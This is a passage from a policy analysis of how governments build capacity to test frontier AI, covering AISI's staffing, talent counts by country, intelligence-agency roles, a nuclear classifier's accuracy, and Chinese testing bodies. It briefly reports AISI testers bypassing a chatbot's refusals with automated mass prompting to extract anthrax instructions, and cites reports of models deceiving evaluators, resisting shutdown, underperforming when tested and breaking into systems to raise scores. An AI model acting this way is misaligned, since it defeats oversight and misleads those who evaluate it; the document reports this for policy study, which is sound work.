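People who understand frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them, and some own shares in those companies. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined. The company was worth about $4 billion in early 2023, and in May 2026 The Star reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion. Hogarth called the sale "expensive". Few governments could ask every engineer they hire to sell such shares, but an engineer who keeps them has a financial interest in the test results.

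Class approvals make conflicts of interest harder to police from outside. The Commission approves the type of job before anyone knows who will fill it, so AISI and its department have to check for conflicts themselves. After a review of exceptions in 2024, the Commission recommended, among other changes, that departments' approval forms include a thorough check for conflicts of interest. A year later, only about half of the organisations it regulates had fully implemented its recommendations.

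A tester who hopes to work for OpenAI might also go easy on its models, though finding a serious flaw in them could help the tester get hired. There is no public evidence that hopes of a job have softened any of AISI's findings. Britain has rules on the jobs officials take after leaving government. The Civil Service Commission took over the cases of senior officials in October 2025 and considered 20 in the first seven weeks, according to *Reflections on our work as 2025 ends* (Owen, 2025). In November 2026 the Commission published a review proposing ways to modernise the rules.

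AISI does not seem to publish a turnover rate, but several of its leaders have left. Irving left in 2026, after about two years in the job, to move back to California for family reasons and start a non-profit with researchers from AISI's alignment team. The institute's careers page lists Yarin Gal as a former research director. Ollie Ilott, a former director, left in August 2025 to run AI policy in the science department. His interim successor, Adam Beaumont, returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ a year later, when Henry de Zoete took over (UKTN, 2026). Some of this turnover is healthy, because people who move within government take their knowledge of AI with them. But a developer negotiating access in 2026 had to deal with a new director midway through the year.

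As fixed terms end, AISI will soon lose more staff or have to file more requests to keep them. If the 15 contracts on the 2025 list started around the dates when AISI reported them, they will all end between April and October 2027. AISI can ask the Commission for extensions, which are usually granted. Of 49 such requests at this pay level in 2024-25, the Commission approved 41 in full and six in part. AISI can also ask to make temporary staff permanent. But the Commission gave the hiring allowance to the science department, which the Burnham government has disbanded, according to Computer Weekly, so AISI may have to renegotiate the allowance first. The engineers must also want to stay, and the top salary AISI can offer them has not changed since before the last pay rise.

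## Where machine-learning researchers live and work

By one recent count, Germany has more AI researchers than Britain, and India has more than either. Yet neither Germany nor India is publicly known to have tested a frontier model before its release. Having many machine-learning researchers in the country is therefore not enough for a government to be able to examine frontier AI, though it may have helped Britain, where many people with the relevant skills already worked within a train ride of Whitehall.

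### Counting researchers

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* has the most useful comparison of countries. Its data come from the company Zeki, which looks for people with visible output, such as research papers, datasets or new models, and calls them AI authors and inventors. The data leave out China and probably miss many engineers at frontier developers who don't publish. The table's estimate of how many people have research training is each country's total multiplied by its share of PhD holders.

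| Country | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Per 100,000 people | With a PhD | Estimated PhD holders | Public record of testing unreleased models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 220,520 | 65 | 42% | 92,600 | Yes |
| India | 50,460 | About 3 | 19% | 9,300 | No |
| Germany | 48,520 | 58 | 26% | 12,500 | No |
| UK | 34,370 | 50 | 51% | 17,600 | Yes |
| Canada | 31,450 | 76 | 37% | 11,500 | No |
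| France | 18,820 | 27 | 41% | 7,700 | No |
| Switzerland | 9,980 | 110 | 44% | 4,400 | No |
| Singapore | 6,610 | 110 | 36% | 2,400 | No |

Britain does better on research training than on total numbers, coming second to the United States in PhD holders. This fits the talent explanation, but Germany and Canada aren't far behind, and a testing team needs very few people. A team of 20 would take 0.2% of Switzerland's authors and inventors, so a general shortage of researchers can't be what stops countries like these from examining frontier AI.

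*Talent in, Talent out* (2026), a data brief from the Berlin think tank Interface, counts people by job rather than output. It uses professional profiles and job postings from September 2025 to sort 1.6 million people into three tiers: people with some knowledge of AI, software and data specialists, and AI researchers and engineers. The data also leave out China's domestic workforce. Germany has more than 17,000 people in the top tier and is catching up with Britain. Science Business, using the same data, reports that Germany's number rose by 65% in a year and Italy's by 117%. No country can train or import specialists that fast, so part of the increase probably comes from people describing their jobs differently.

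A third method counts papers at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) reports that The Economist assigned each paper to the country where its first author works and found China and the United States in the lead. First authors are often students, and City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that nearly half of China's researchers are still in education. This count is therefore a better guide to the supply of researchers over the next decade than to who could build a cyber range today.

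In samples of NeurIPS authors, the share working at Chinese institutions rose from 11% in 2019 to 28% in 2022, while the share at American institutions fell from 59% to 42%. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracks the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had earned their first degree in China and were working in the United States. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, despite visa problems and political suspicion. This supports one premise of the talent explanation, that established researchers rarely want to move abroad. But all 100 had already moved once, so a government that recruits abroad may do better with people early in their careers.

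### A much rarer skill

None of these datasets counts the people who can tell whether a model is dangerous. In May 2026 The Star described four of AISI's experts getting a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. It refused their direct questions, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it answered. A good machine-learning engineer could write that algorithm, but judging whether the recipe would work takes a specialist in biological weapons.

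The AI Security Institute employs former weapons inspectors, public-health researchers and codebreakers, and in October 2026 it was advertising jobs in cyber attack, chemical and biological risk, human influence and red teaming. A microbiologist who could do its work on biological risk might not appear in any count of AI talent, and most people with a NeurIPS paper probably have no experience of breaking into computer networks.

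Nobody seems to have counted these specialists by country, so the most important version of the talent explanation is untested. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in February 2024 that it had taken on 23 new researchers since October and had begun testing models before release. Few people outside the developers can have run such tests before then, so AISI could hardly have filled its team with experienced testers, even by hiring abroad, and some of its researchers must have learned on the job.

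### The London cluster

London had an unusually good supply of people who could learn to examine frontier AI. Google DeepMind, founded there in 2010, employs about 2,000 people in Britain, about 20 times as many as AISI has on its technical staff. University College London is in the city, and Oxford and Cambridge are nearby. Mediafax's *Silicon Valley are un nou rival*, a Romanian summary of an article in Nature, reports that many start-ups and research organisations grew up around DeepMind. London also has organisations that specialise in evaluation, such as Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people using or testing them.

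The American developers are now expanding in London. OpenAI had around 30 researchers there in early 2026 and plans to make the city its largest research hub outside the United States, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*. The Next Web's *US AI giants are colonising London* reports that Anthropic has taken office space for 800 people, about four times its London staff at the time.

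This growth brings more potential recruits for AISI to London, but it also gives them more places to work. City AM reports that senior AI engineers at Google in Britain can earn well over £1 million, about seven times AISI's top technical salary.

DeepMind may have affected Britain's politics as much as its labour market. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), says that DeepMind's progress raised concern in Britain about catastrophic risk from around 2012. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, later briefed Rishi Sunak in person. It is therefore hard to tell how much of Britain's ability to examine frontier AI comes from talent and how much from politics, because the company that employed many of the researchers also helped to get ministers interested.

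### Why DeepMind doesn't make Britain a host state

DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company, Alphabet, is American, so its researchers can count as British or American talent, depending on the question. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* records both the country where a researcher works and the country where the employer has its headquarters. Someone at the American office of Tencent, a Chinese company, is therefore recorded as working in the United States for a Chinese institution. If "headquarters" means the parent company's, a DeepMind researcher in London works in Britain for an American institution.

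DeepMind's ownership matters much more to a government that wants to control a model than to a tester looking for a job in London. British law applies to DeepMind's offices and staff in London, but Google decides when to release Gemini, and American export controls apply to Google. In June 2026 the US government's order against Anthropic covered the company's foreign employees. A similar order against Google could deny British researchers access to a model they had helped to build.

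Google bought DeepMind, a leading British AI company, for around $500 million in 2014, before frontier models existed. Chatham House argues that the sale started a steady movement of researchers to the United States and, within Britain, from universities to better-paid jobs. It adds that "just one UK-founded AI frontier lab" could transform the country's prospects of having its own advanced AI. A separate Chatham House article, *The UK can cement its place in the global AI race* (2025), blames an underdeveloped investment system for leaving British capital untapped.

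Having DeepMind nearby still helps AISI. Fortune (2025) reports that AISI tests Google DeepMind's models and that the two planned joint research on monitoring a model's written reasoning, on AI's emotional effects and on employment. Google DeepMind (2025) promised to share proprietary models, data and ideas for this research. However, AISI's best-documented tests are of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco. AISI can evidently get deep access to a developer's models without the developer having its headquarters in London, although a London headquarters may make that access less fragile. In October 2026, AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon while its access to the newest Anthropic model was in doubt.

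### Where AISI's people came from

AISI's first senior recruits came largely from British universities and AI companies. According to the institute's own timeline, the taskforce hired professors from Oxford and Cambridge in its first 11 weeks, up to September 2023. By the end of October it had added leaders from OpenAI and from Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit that tests AI systems. By February 2024 it had added others from DeepMind and Oxford, and by May it had more than 30 technical staff.

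The Oxford and Cambridge appointments are the best evidence that local talent helped. The taskforce made them before it had tested anything or had working access to unreleased models, so it could offer recruits little besides its purpose. Professors are easier to persuade to take a secondment an hour from home than to emigrate. A government without such universities nearby could have made the same offer, but would probably have waited longer for an answer.

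London didn't have everyone AISI wanted to hire. In May 2024 the institute announced an office in San Francisco, which it said would help it hire more top talent, work closely with the US AI Safety Institute and meet more of the AI research community. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, emphasised Britain's international leadership and its partnership with the United States, according to BusinessCloud. An office near OpenAI and Anthropic also makes it easier to discuss tests with them, which may have been reason enough to open one.

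AISI doesn't seem to publish how many of its staff work in San Francisco. At least seven of the eight vacancies it was advertising in October 2026 were in London, so it doesn't appear to recruit mainly through its American office. Some Americans have come to London instead. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, studied at Harvard and chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco.

### Strong research, little testing

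Canada is the hardest case for the talent explanation. It has almost as many AI authors and inventors as Britain, about 50% more per person, and famous research centres in Montreal and Toronto. In 2023, before Canada had an institute of its own, the British government was already using Canadian expertise. Yoshua Bengio, the best-known researcher in Montreal, joined the British taskforce's advisory board that year and chaired the scientific report agreed at Bletchley, which AISI coordinated.

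Canada's delay in setting up an institute to employ testers explains its late start better than a shortage of people to hire. Ottawa didn't announce funding for an institute until 2024, by which time Britain was already testing unreleased models. Canada has more than 30,000 AI authors and inventors, so it could have found 20 testers even though it lost more AI talent than it gained in 2025. Its net outflow that year was about three times Germany's by the AI Index's measure, according to ThePrint.

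France has a smaller research community for its population, but Paris has dozens of AI labs and the developer Mistral. Recruitment has become harder there, and French visas for salaried workers fell by 15.9% in 2025, according to Interface. These changes came too late to explain why France had no British-style testing team in 2023 or 2024. France's emphasis on innovation is a more plausible explanation, since a government that mainly wants its researchers to build French AI has less reason to pay them to test American models.

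Switzerland doesn't seem to have founded a testing institute. CEPA names Germany, Brazil, Israel and China among the later founders, but not Switzerland, although a Swiss university or agency may do some of this work without being called a testing institute. Switzerland ranks first in the AI Index for researchers per person, and Swiss authors contributed to seven of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2024, compared with nine for Britain. With an economy of roughly $900 billion, it could also pay for a minimal team without spending a larger share of its GDP than Britain does. But Switzerland wasn't one of the ten countries that developers promised access for testing in 2023, so its ministers had less reason to hire testers.

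After AISI tested Mythos in April 2026, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that Britain would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security, and that many countries wanted to learn from AISI (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Kendall had an interest in promoting the institute, but if countries with so many researchers want British advice, they probably lack testing experience more than technical talent.

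ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, provides limited evidence on whether a government body needs to be near a research hub. Its headquarters are in Athens, which isn't a major centre of machine learning. But it can recruit from 27 countries, and it has published too little about its tests of Mythos 5 to show how well it can do them.

### Cause or effect

AISI has also increased the supply of people it depends on. By February 2026 its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, had raised £27 million with partners and was paying for 60 projects. Researchers elsewhere can use Inspect, AISI's testing software, and so get practice with the tools AISI uses. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that British companies could benefit from a pool of workers trained on it.

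GovAI and the AI company Faculty are older than AISI, and Apollo Research started in the same year. One account therefore gives AISI too much credit by describing all three as part of an ecosystem that emerged around it and the Bletchley summit. AISI may have helped them grow, but they were also part of the expertise that Britain could draw on from the start.

The American companies' expansion is equally hard to credit to AISI. OpenAI cited Britain's concentration of talent in machine learning and the sciences, and its collaboration between disciplines. Interface also finds that more AI workers are now moving from the United States to Europe than the other way. London would probably have gained researchers in 2025 and 2026 even without a testing institute.

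The order of events suggests that local talent first helped create Britain's capacity and later was partly a result of it. Oxford and Cambridge supplied senior people before AISI had a track record. Once AISI could offer access to unreleased models and experienced colleagues, it became more attractive to someone like Davies. A country with fewer researchers could perhaps start this process by recruiting from abroad, though neither Britain nor the United States had to do so.

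Some of the expertise AISI builds up also leaves Britain. Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, is starting his non-profit in California. Jade Leung gave up her full-time jobs as AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the end of September 2026, for personal reasons. She remains involved as AISI's vice-chair and is also taking a part-time fellowship at Stanford, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Other staff could leave AISI without leaving Britain. Anthropic's new London office has room for about 600 more people, and AISI's testers already know the company's models.

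## Security and intelligence agencies as a source of evaluators

Some of the hardest specialists to recruit already work for intelligence agencies and government weapons laboratories, which can lend a testing body vetted staff, secure computers and classified knowledge. There is good evidence that agencies add capacity for some tests. A connection to national security might also protect the body's budget and persuade developers to give it access, but there is much less evidence for this.

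### What a new institute lacks

A civilian institute can hire an engineer much faster than it can get one cleared to see secrets. British guidance normally expects five years of UK residence before a Security Check, which allows regular access to secret material, and ten years before Developed Vetting, which regular top-secret work requires. AISI's freedom to hire foreigners therefore helps little with its most sensitive tests. An American who has just left OpenAI can test a chatbot in London but can't easily get access to intelligence on another country's weapons programme. Intelligence agencies already have people with that access, though most of them presumably know less about language models.

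Secure computers matter to developers too. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which draws on consultations with 39 experts, reports that developers restrict outside testers' access because of security concerns. It lists seven risks, including theft of the model, accidental exposure and stolen login details. Its remedies, such as giving testers only the access they need and ending it on a fixed date, are routine in intelligence work. But the study, which Google supported, covers only testers outside government, so it doesn't show that developers would trust an agency more. Developers have some reason to doubt that agencies can keep secrets safe. In 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's hacking tools, and a year later the WannaCry attackers used one of them, disrupting British hospitals.

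Agencies also know what real attacks look like. Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) argues that cyber tests need agencies that understand offensive operations, and biological tests need agencies that know dangerous pathogens. Scale AI sells evaluations and wants governments to commission more of them, but its point about expertise is sound for weapons. It is less convincing for cyber attack, because many private companies legally break into clients' networks to find weaknesses, whereas nuclear weapons design has no comparable private market. SpecterOps, one such company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) both helped AISI with its hardest cyber range.

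### Testing a model on nuclear secrets

American law treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment somebody produces it, even outside government. A developer can ask its model about such weapons, but its staff may not know whether the answer is right. An answer key would also be secret, so only the government can properly assess the model's answers.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, began working with Anthropic in April 2024 to test whether AI would share sensitive nuclear information. That October, President Biden told the department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

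Anthropic reports that NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous information out of its Claude models in a secure environment. The agency then wrote a list of signs that separate worrying conversations from those about topics such as nuclear energy or medicine. It left out the most sensitive knowledge so that it could share the list with Anthropic. The company used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic tested the classifier on artificial conversations, and the NNSA checked the results. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 artificial prompts.

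The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% correctly overall. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were worrying (if the share is *p*, then 1 − 0.052*p* = 0.962), so only about 80 of the 300 were harmless. With so few harmless prompts, the true false-alarm rate could be almost 4% even though the test produced no false alarms. Even a low rate matters in real use, where nearly all conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless. If 10 in 100,000 were worrying, a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless conversations. Anthropic did get false alarms in real use when people discussed news from the Middle East, though a second check, which examined several flagged conversations together, correctly classed them as harmless.

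The classifier is therefore less proven than its accuracy suggests. The NNSA's contribution is still clear, because an institute without access to nuclear secrets could not have written a trustworthy list.

### GCHQ and the British institute

The Star reports that AISI recruits from British intelligence agencies as well as universities and companies. Its closest technical counterpart is GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency, whose head claims "decades of expertise in machine learning" in LBC's *AI is ‘unstoppable force’ that the UK must harness for good*. GCHQ breaks into foreign networks, and it also includes the National Cyber Security Centre, which defends British ones. AISI can therefore get advice on both attack and defence from one partner.

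Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director for a year until summer 2026, had been a senior AI official at GCHQ. AISI tested Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 while he was in charge, and Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from it soon after he left. AISI had been testing unreleased models for more than a year before he arrived, so his background probably does not explain the earlier access. American policy is a likelier cause of the later refusal than his departure.

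AISI also provides expertise to the agencies. In October 2026 MI5, the domestic security service, announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre that draws on AISI, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency. UA.News' *MI5 establishes AI threat assessment center in the UK* reports that the centre should help prevent agencies from producing conflicting assessments. In LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*, MI5's head, Ken McCallum, names biological weapons as the misuse that worries him most, though he says it has not happened yet. A good assessment of that risk needs both MI5, which knows more about who wants such a weapon, and AISI, which knows more about what information a model would give them.

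The agencies' interest goes beyond terrorists. A year earlier, McCallum said that MI5, GCHQ and AISI should be thinking about AI systems that escape human control, according to The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* (2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that AISI and the NCSC are now working with the government's digital department on how to contain AI agents that cause such incidents.

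### From "Safety" to "Security"

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the institute on 14 February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also announced that the institute would run a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, objected to the exclusion of bias.

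Britain may have chosen the name partly to appeal to Washington. Three days earlier, both countries had declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, where Vice President JD Vance had criticised excessive concern about AI safety. An institute with "security" in its name was easier to present to the new American administration. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start. That is mostly true of its model tests, although its predecessor had demonstrated bias in a model at Bletchley.

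AISI's work changed less than its name. It still studies how AI can manipulate people, and later in 2025 it published research showing that chatbots can shift people's political opinions. That research doesn't require classified knowledge. AISI's published work on manipulation isn't clearly weaker than its published work on cyber attacks and weapons, so the agencies probably account for only part of what it can do.

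### The American agencies

Before June 2026, the United States had a system much like Britain's, in which a civilian body ran the tests and borrowed experts. The Commerce Department set up the TRAINS Taskforce in November 2024, with members from the Pentagon, the NSA, the Department of Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories. The laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore design nuclear weapons, so the testing centre could consult experts it could never have hired on its own budget.

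CAISI gave some details in the May 2026 announcement that the White House later told it to remove. It said that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from across government could take part. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the new partners' models would be tested in classified environments. The announcement says only that the agreements "support" such testing, so it is unclear how often it happens.

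President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave security agencies the lead on cyber tests. It requires the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the government's cyber-defence agency, to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". NIST, the testing centre's parent agency, is only one of the bodies the agencies must consult. The process covers only cyber capabilities, so it doesn't provide for tests on biological or nuclear weapons.

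The NSA has the expertise to evaluate frontier AI but also needs it for other work. The agency's AI Security Center supplies most of the technical knowledge for a task force that assesses how to run commercial models on top-secret networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. The NSA also cannot assume it will get access to models. In August its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that it was seeking "access to all the models". ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026) notes that he did not confirm whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model.

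The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House policy office, supplies authority more than expertise. Its influence comes from deciding how agencies work together and from speaking to companies for the president. Its request in September that developers withhold models from AISI shows how much a security office can affect testing without doing any itself.

### France's security secretariat

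France founded its National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) in January 2025 without creating a new legal body. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which reports to the prime minister, steers it jointly with the economy ministry's directorate for business. INESIA's members include the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, which belongs to the secretariat, and three civilian bodies with technical expertise.

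INESIA therefore has good connections to the centre of government and a partner that knows how to protect secrets. It may have more difficulty getting help from people with offensive skills, because ANSSI's job is defence and France leaves attacks on foreign networks to its armed forces and foreign intelligence service. This separation gives companies more reason to tell ANSSI about their security weaknesses, but INESIA has to look outside its own membership for people who attack networks. There is no public record of INESIA testing a frontier model before release.

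### Strong agencies and no public tests

If strong agencies were enough, many more governments would be testing unreleased models. The table compares governments with different security ties.

| Government | Security ties | Public record of testing unreleased models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK | GCHQ and the NCSC work with a civilian institute | Yes |
| US | Agencies advise a civilian centre; the NSA has a leading role in cyber tests since June 2026 | Yes |
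| France | Security secretariat jointly steers the institute | No |
| Canada, Australia | Strong signals-intelligence agencies; role in testing unclear | No |
| Israel | Strong military cyber units; role in testing unclear | No |
| Singapore, South Korea | Institutes at a university and a research institute; no prominent role for intelligence agencies | No |

Canada and Australia are the clearest cases. Their agencies share intelligence with Britain and the United States through the Five Eyes alliance, but neither government had a testing team ready to take up the developers' 2023 promise.

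Israel is well known for its cyber skill, especially that of the military's Unit 8200. Its government may test models in secret or not at all, and outsiders cannot tell which. Some Israeli expertise reaches developers through private companies such as Irregular, which has Israeli founders and specialises in testing what models can do in cyber attacks. A country's experts can therefore help developers examine frontier AI while its government learns only what the developers or the testing company choose to share.

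Institutes without prominent agency partners have no public record of such tests either, but they also lack Britain's budget or America's authority over developers, so the lack of agency partners may not be the reason. Private testers such as METR, a non-profit that measures how well models carry out long tasks, and Apollo Research evaluate frontier models without an intelligence agency's support. Tests of long tasks or deception don't require state secrets. Agencies seem to be essential for some weapons tests, useful for cyber tests and unnecessary for much of the rest.

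### Does a security label bring money and access?

A security label does not necessarily bring more money. The Trump administration refocused the American testing centre on national security in 2025, as Hurel and colleagues describe, but the centre's appropriation stayed at $10 million. The label may have helped to prevent a cut, since an administration hostile to "AI safety" kept the centre open. In Britain the budget rose in the same year as the name change, but by then AISI also had a good record and two years of political support.

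The evidence on access is mixed. CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI followed its new focus on security, but also came a month after Mythos alarmed Washington. A security agency's practical usefulness may matter more than its label. The NSA kept working with Anthropic even while the defence secretary was trying to remove the company's products from the military, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*.

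Treating new models as a security matter can even put foreign governments at a disadvantage. Once American officials did so, they had a reason to keep the models from foreigners. GCHQ and the NSA have shared intelligence since the 1940s, but that relationship did not oblige the United States to share new models, and it did not protect AISI from the interruption in September.

### The case for secrecy, and its price

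Some tests cannot safely be made public. A detailed report on how a model broke into a power company's network would help the next attacker, and an answer key for a biological weapons test would itself be dangerous. Hickok (2026), who criticizes the NSA's role, accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Keeping the questions secret also prevents a developer from training its model to pass them.

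Hickok objects that the June order keeps much more than the questions secret. It doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, any role. Researchers can't find out where the NSA set its threshold or whether it treats companies alike. Even some of a developer's own engineers may not learn how their model did, because they lack security clearance.

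Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) contrasts AI testing with car safety, where the government crashes cars into walls and publishes the data. The comparison is limited because AI test data might help someone attack a hospital, while crash data would not. But a government can keep the test questions secret and still publish the score, the conditions and the main limitations. AISI did roughly that with Mythos Preview, and the NNSA found a way to share usable advice about nuclear weapons. AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies, but it publishes enough for outsiders to judge some of its methods.

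Agencies also want to use the models they test. An intelligence agency may see a model's skill at breaking into networks as useful, though a safety tester would treat it as a danger. The agency might also prefer to exploit a software flaw that the model discovers rather than tell the manufacturer. There is no public evidence that this conflict of interest has distorted a test of frontier AI, but there probably wouldn't be any when the results are classified. A civilian body with its own staff and the right to publish offers some protection, which is one reason the halt to CAISI's reports matters.

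A security mandate can leave out harms that affect far more people than a biological attack is likely to. The best defence of Britain's decision to drop bias from AISI's work is that universities and charities can test a released model for it without secret information, so AISI should do the work they can't. But universities and charities rarely get a model before release, when the developer can still correct it easily, and they can't report their findings directly to ministers.

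Foreign partners lose the most when a security agency does the evaluating. According to Hindustan Times, analysts told the Wall Street Journal that such an agency was unlikely to share its findings with the public and other researchers the way CAISI had. Close allies may still receive some findings through intelligence channels. A government outside those alliances, such as Kenya's, can use a published British report to adapt its defences but may never learn that a classified American one exists.

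## China as a test of the explanations

China has nearly all the advantages that the explanations treat as important. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and other leading developers are based there, and the state can give them orders. It also has money, researchers and large security agencies. Yet there is no public record of a Chinese state body testing an unreleased model for dangerous capabilities. Either these advantages are not enough to produce such testing, or the testing is not public.

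The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, checks chatbots' answers against content rules and registers services before the public can use them. But a model can pass those checks and still be able to hack into a bank's computer systems.

### What Chinese bodies have tested

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, looks from abroad like China's counterpart to Britain's AISI. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a network that mainly represents China in international discussions and isn't set up to test models. When CnAISDA launched, Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, questioned the association's domestic mandate and testing ability in *AI Safety in China #19*.

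The association held a closed-door workshop on evaluation in July 2026. According to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, 2026), the speakers presented work by two members, Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Laboratory. The association brings together testers who work for its members.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has published the broadest tests. For *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), it tested Chinese and Western models in seven areas: cyber attack, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, deception, AI research without human control, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. It used two thresholds. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards, and one that crosses the red line is too dangerous to develop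 or deploy further.

No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber attack or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication or deception, and most models crossed it for persuasion. The laboratory couldn't rule out that most models were past the yellow line for biological and chemical weapons, and said a firmer answer would need more detailed work on how an attacker might use the models.

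A state-backed body ran these tests for catastrophic risk, so China has people who can do such work. But the models were already on the market, so the laboratory needed no special access. It also relied on Concordia AI, which is not a state body, for the biological and chemical tests. The cyber result is out of date because it came nine months before AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, is closer to government. In July 2025 it released safety grades for 15 models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.AI) and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable", the safest category, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. But CAICT publishes most of its results without the models' names, so a bank choosing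 between models would learn little from them. The grades also don't show how far a model could get in a real attack.

In February 2026 CAICT added frontier risks to its benchmark, including deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* calls this a significant expansion, because CAICT's published results had narrowed in 2025 to hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and the security of coding models. CAICT's first results of 2026 covered AI agents that run on phones and other devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many failed to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. CAICT seems not to have published results for the frontier risks yet.

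TC260, China's main standards committee for AI safety, decides what others should test for. In March 2026 it set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. The group discussed 16 proposed national standards in May, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a TC260 report on AI agents that proposes a standard for testing their security. These standards could eventually give Chinese testers a common method.

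### Did leaders care about other risks?

The political explanation fits China well if its leaders were slow to take catastrophic risk seriously. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that TC260 first described a future loss of control over AI in a September 2024 framework. CAICT added loss of control to its benchmark 17 months later. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for AI to "always remain under human control".

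By September 2026 the subject had become much more concrete. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that models may deceive evaluators and hide what they can do. It cites industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, or broke into real systems to improve their scores. If Chinese state testers had seen the same behaviour themselves, the framework would have been a natural place to report it.

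Other official work still concentrates on different risks. In July 2026, the month of Xi's speech, a second institute under the industry ministry began recruiting partners for its own benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists its six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. None of them covers whether a model could help build a weapon or attack a power grid. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after analysts visited the World Artificial Intelligence Conference that month, reports that regulators were still mainly concerned with information security and content, and that Chinese labs generally treated safety as compliance.

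An earlier CAICT test shows how this focus can affect what testers find. CAICT and Ant Group examined the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 and found content in sensitive categories in 6% of cases, which CAICT called a new type of content security risk. A tester worried about loss of control would have read the same reasoning for signs that the model was planning to deceive its users.

The law doesn't yet demand much either. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor cited in ChinAI, says the rules for frontier AI don't require regular red teaming and rely mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government. The revised Cybersecurity Law of October 2025 promises better risk monitoring and evaluation, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that the promise appears in a chapter on general state support. The legislature included AI in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but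 has not published a draft law, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

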